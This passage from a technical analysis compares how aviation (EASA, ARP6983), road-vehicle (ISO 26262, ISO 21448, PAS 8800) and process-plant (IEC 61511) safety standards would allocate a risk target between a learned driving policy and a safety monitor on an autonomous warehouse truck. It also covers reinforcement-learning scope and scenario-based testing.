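ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest. A rating below A, called QM for quality management, means ordinary good engineering is enough. The level depends on how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily people can avoid harm.

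Designers can split a requirement between two parts of the vehicle:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

Each part must be able to meet the original safety requirement by itself. If one part performs the normal function and the other protects against its failures, the protective part should get the higher level. Designers may split a requirement more than once, which the aviation scheme described by Fenn and colleagues does not allow.

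The two parts must be sufficiently independent, which two copies of the same software normally are not. Engineers analyse common causes of failure and cascading failures, in which a fault in one part makes the other fail. They must control every cause that could violate the original requirement, using measures that match that requirement's level.

After a split, the limits on random hardware failures still apply to all the hardware together. The rate at which these failures violate the safety requirement must be below 10⁻⁷ per hour for a level C hazard and below 10⁻⁸ per hour for level D.

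ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and a monitor that works as designed but can't detect a person lying below its beam is not malfunctioning. Harm from such limitations falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448, which lets developers define their own criterion for acceptable risk, which can be an accident rate. A learned component's errors often fall under ISO 21448, so developers can use λ in the safety argument for that standard, though not in the ASIL split.

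### Process plants: separate layers with a cap

IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, comes closest to the calculation used for the truck. Engineers start with the rate of a dangerous event, such as a control failure that lets pressure climb. They multiply it by the probability that each protection layer fails on demand, and any combination of layers is acceptable if the result meets the target. For an automatic protection system, the SIL gives the range of that probability:

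| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

IEC 61511 limits what engineers may claim for the ordinary control system, which runs the plant day to day and is not built to a safety standard. They may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one failure in 100,000 hours. If they also use the system as a protection layer, they may not claim that it reduces risk more than tenfold. Like the British claim limits, these caps apply however good the system's record is. To claim more, engineers have to develop the control system as a safety system under IEC 61511.

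Engineers must also assess common causes of failure between the layers, and between the layers and the control system. Under the standard's guidance, each protection layer should be specific to the hazard, independent of the event that started it, dependable and auditable. Each independent layer should also reduce the risk at least tenfold.

### The truck under each scheme

Applying the three schemes to the truck shows how differently they treat the same design, even though the truck is not an aircraft, a car or a chemical plant. Its T of 10⁻⁷ per hour equals aviation's limit for failures classed as hazardous, which require level B. The road-vehicle scheme gives ASIL C if a collision would cause severe but survivable injuries, the truck passes aisle ends throughout the day and a person in its path could hardly get out of the way.

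| | Aviation | Road vehicles | Process plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Level D, or C in an equal split | QM or ASIL A | Claim of 10⁻⁵ unsafe commands per hour at best |
| Monitor | Level B, or C in an equal split | ASIL C or B | Fails on at most 1 demand in 200 |
| Credit for a measured λ of 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | None | None in the ASIL split | None beyond the cap |

The monitor requirement in the last column is the truck's budget of 5 × 10⁻⁸ divided by the capped rate of 10⁻⁵, which gives 5 × 10⁻³, or SIL 2. With a β of 0.05, the truck's monitor lets 6% of unsafe commands through. At the capped rate, those commands would cause 6 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, 12 times the truck's budget.

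An assessor who looked only at hardware could overlook this. The monitor is out of order on one demand in 1,000, which is good enough for SIL 2. If the assessor used that figure as the layer's whole failure probability, they would calculate 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour for the truck, a sixtieth of the rate with misses and common causes included.

Adding the speed limiter would not solve the problem, because even a perfect one would cut the risk from unsafe commands at most fivefold, and a layer must cut risk at least tenfold. The engineers would have to improve the monitor or remove the shared causes.

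The cap's one benefit for developers is that it reduces the testing they need. Showing that λ is below 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000 hours without an unsafe command, which 1,000 trucks would complete in about three weeks. Showing that it is below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ would take the same trucks nine months and earn no additional credit.

The road-vehicle scheme places the weakest requirements on the policy. If the monitor meets ASIL C, the policy needs only ordinary quality management. A policy that issued one unsafe command an hour could satisfy that split, but the truck would hit someone about every 17 hours because of gaps in the monitor and shared causes of failure. Developers would have to use ISO 21448 to rule this out.

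The process-plant scheme suits a learned policy best of the three. It assigns the policy a rate, assumes that the rate is poor, and leaves the rest of the risk reduction to a device that engineers can analyse. Its weakness is that the policy's developers have no reason to improve λ beyond the cap.

### Aviation's guidance on machine learning

EASA's 2024 guidance, Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, accepts estimates of failure probability for a learned component. When a safety assessment must be quantitative, performance measurements should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each of the component's failure modes. Engineers then analyse how later processing changes these probabilities, much as the credit formula converts λ into a rate of unstopped commands. EASA acknowledges that connecting probabilities in machine learning with safety analysis is difficult and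 needs further investigation.

A component needs an assurance level as well as a numerical risk target. EASA will initially accept a learned component only if it contains no items at level A or B, and it does not allow developers to lower the level of items inside the component. It does allow separate learned components to have different levels. On the truck, a learned monitor therefore could not take the level B role. Under the equal split, which puts the policy and monitor both at level C, both could be learned if their developers could show that the two were independent.

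Establishing independence would take more than separate teams. EASA advises designers to take particular care when they duplicate a function to improve reliability, for example by checking that supposedly independent parts have uncorrelated errors. For the truck's two channels, checking this at the required rates would take about as long as testing the complete truck.

EASA also proposes estimating the error rate on new inputs by adding a margin to the rate on known data. Engineers can take this margin from a generalisation bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a common bound, gives a margin of √(ln 20 / 2n) at 95% confidence after n independent test cases. At ten aisle ends an hour, the truck's λ of 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour equals 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per aisle end. Reducing the margin to that size would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ aisle ends, or more than four million years of work for 1,000 trucks. Under the rule of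 three, 3.6 × 10⁷ aisle ends without an error would be enough. Where the margin is too large, EASA suggests finding a stronger bound or changing the system's architecture, and adding a monitor is one such change.

The guidance also covers the period after approval. EASA expects developers to decide in advance which data to record in service, and to set target values and thresholds for detecting when a design assumption no longer holds. For the truck, one threshold could apply to the number of justified monitor stops per 10,000 hours.

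The draft standard from SAE and EUROCAE, ARP6983/ED-324, also stops at level C, so developers cannot use it if the hazard analysis assigns the learned component a higher level. For air traffic control software, the draft admits some levels that EASA's guidance excludes. If adopted, it would give developers a recognised way to bring a learned function up to level C, which Fenn and colleagues were unsure anyone could do.

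Publication is behind schedule. The first ballot, in April 2025, received about 1,800 comments, and the committee then planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Whether a safety standard covers a learned policy can depend on how developers trained it. The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only if learning stops before the model enters service. A truck policy trained to imitate recordings of human drivers could fall within its scope, but one trained by trial and reward, known as reinforcement learning, could not, even if it drove identically. SAE and EUROCAE plan to include reinforcement learning in the second issue. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, of Delft University of Technology, conclude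 that the existing aviation framework provides no adequate way to show that reinforcement learning complies, and they propose their own certification requirements.

EASA's Issue 2 would also exclude the truck because nobody supervises it as it drives, and Issue 2 covers only systems that assist people or work with them. EASA (2026) has since proposed an Issue 3 that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no human present. It is still a proposal; the agency released it on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August.

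EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. In a paper for a September 2026 aviation conference, EASA says its first proposal, NPA 2025-07 of 10 November 2025, responds to the EU AI Act's requirements. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI-based assistance and teamwork between people and AI, and that a second will apply the framework to each area of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA confirms that it is deliberately limiting how critical AI systems may be at first. It also rules out learning during operation, so developers must retrain offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change.

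The conference paper includes EASA's proposal that software tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. The proposal covers tools that approved organisations use. It would help the truck's engineers if regulators extended it to controllers in operation, but a monitor with a coverage of 0.99 would still not provide the full verification it requires.

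### Standards for AI in other machines

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI in machines generally. It distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function, using AI to develop a safety function, and using a conventional safety function to protect a machine that AI controls. The truck with its scanner-based monitor falls into the third category. As a technical report, TR 5469 describes methods and risks but sets no requirements, and it gives no numerical share of the risk target that developers can claim.

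A successor, TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. Its first part covers the same three uses and works alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The truck's engineers would therefore still need a standard such as IEC 61508 for the monitor. A third part, which will contain worked examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Neither part is yet a basis for claiming a share of the risk target.

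For road vehicles, ISO published PAS 8800 in December 2024, extending ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. Under PAS 8800, developers derive the AI system's requirements from the vehicle's. These requirements can include error rates, so developers can give the AI system a numerical share of the risk target, but PAS 8800 sets no standard value for that share. Developers have to justify both the number and the evidence for it.

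### An average or a limit for every situation

The 2025 National Academies report is advice to researchers and engineers, not a standard, but it supports dividing a target between a learned component and the rest of a machine. It describes the component's accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the error rate and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design. Developers can plot accuracy against the amount of training data to estimate how much more data they need to reach the target.

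However, a single average such as λ would not meet the report's recommendations, which are to divide the machine's operating conditions into scenarios and verify the component's performance in each. Suppose a child strays into the truck's path once in two million hours. A policy that never recognised children would issue 5 × 10⁻⁷ unsafe commands per hour as a result, but its total λ could still be below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. Testing each scenario separately would reveal this failure. If the policy made no mistakes in 299 simulated encounters with children, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence that it responds safely in at least 99% of such encounters, provided the simulation was realistic.

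Engineers can still calculate λ from these results by weighting each one by how often its scenario arises. This keeps the share of the risk target and shows which situations use it up. The calculation does not cover situations missing from the list. The National Academies report proposes a detector for unfamiliar inputs for each learned component, but warns that developers can't check before deployment whether the unfamiliar inputs in their tests resemble those the machine will encounter. It also recommends that a separate team specify and collect the test data, so that the test is more likely to include situations the policy's developers forgot.
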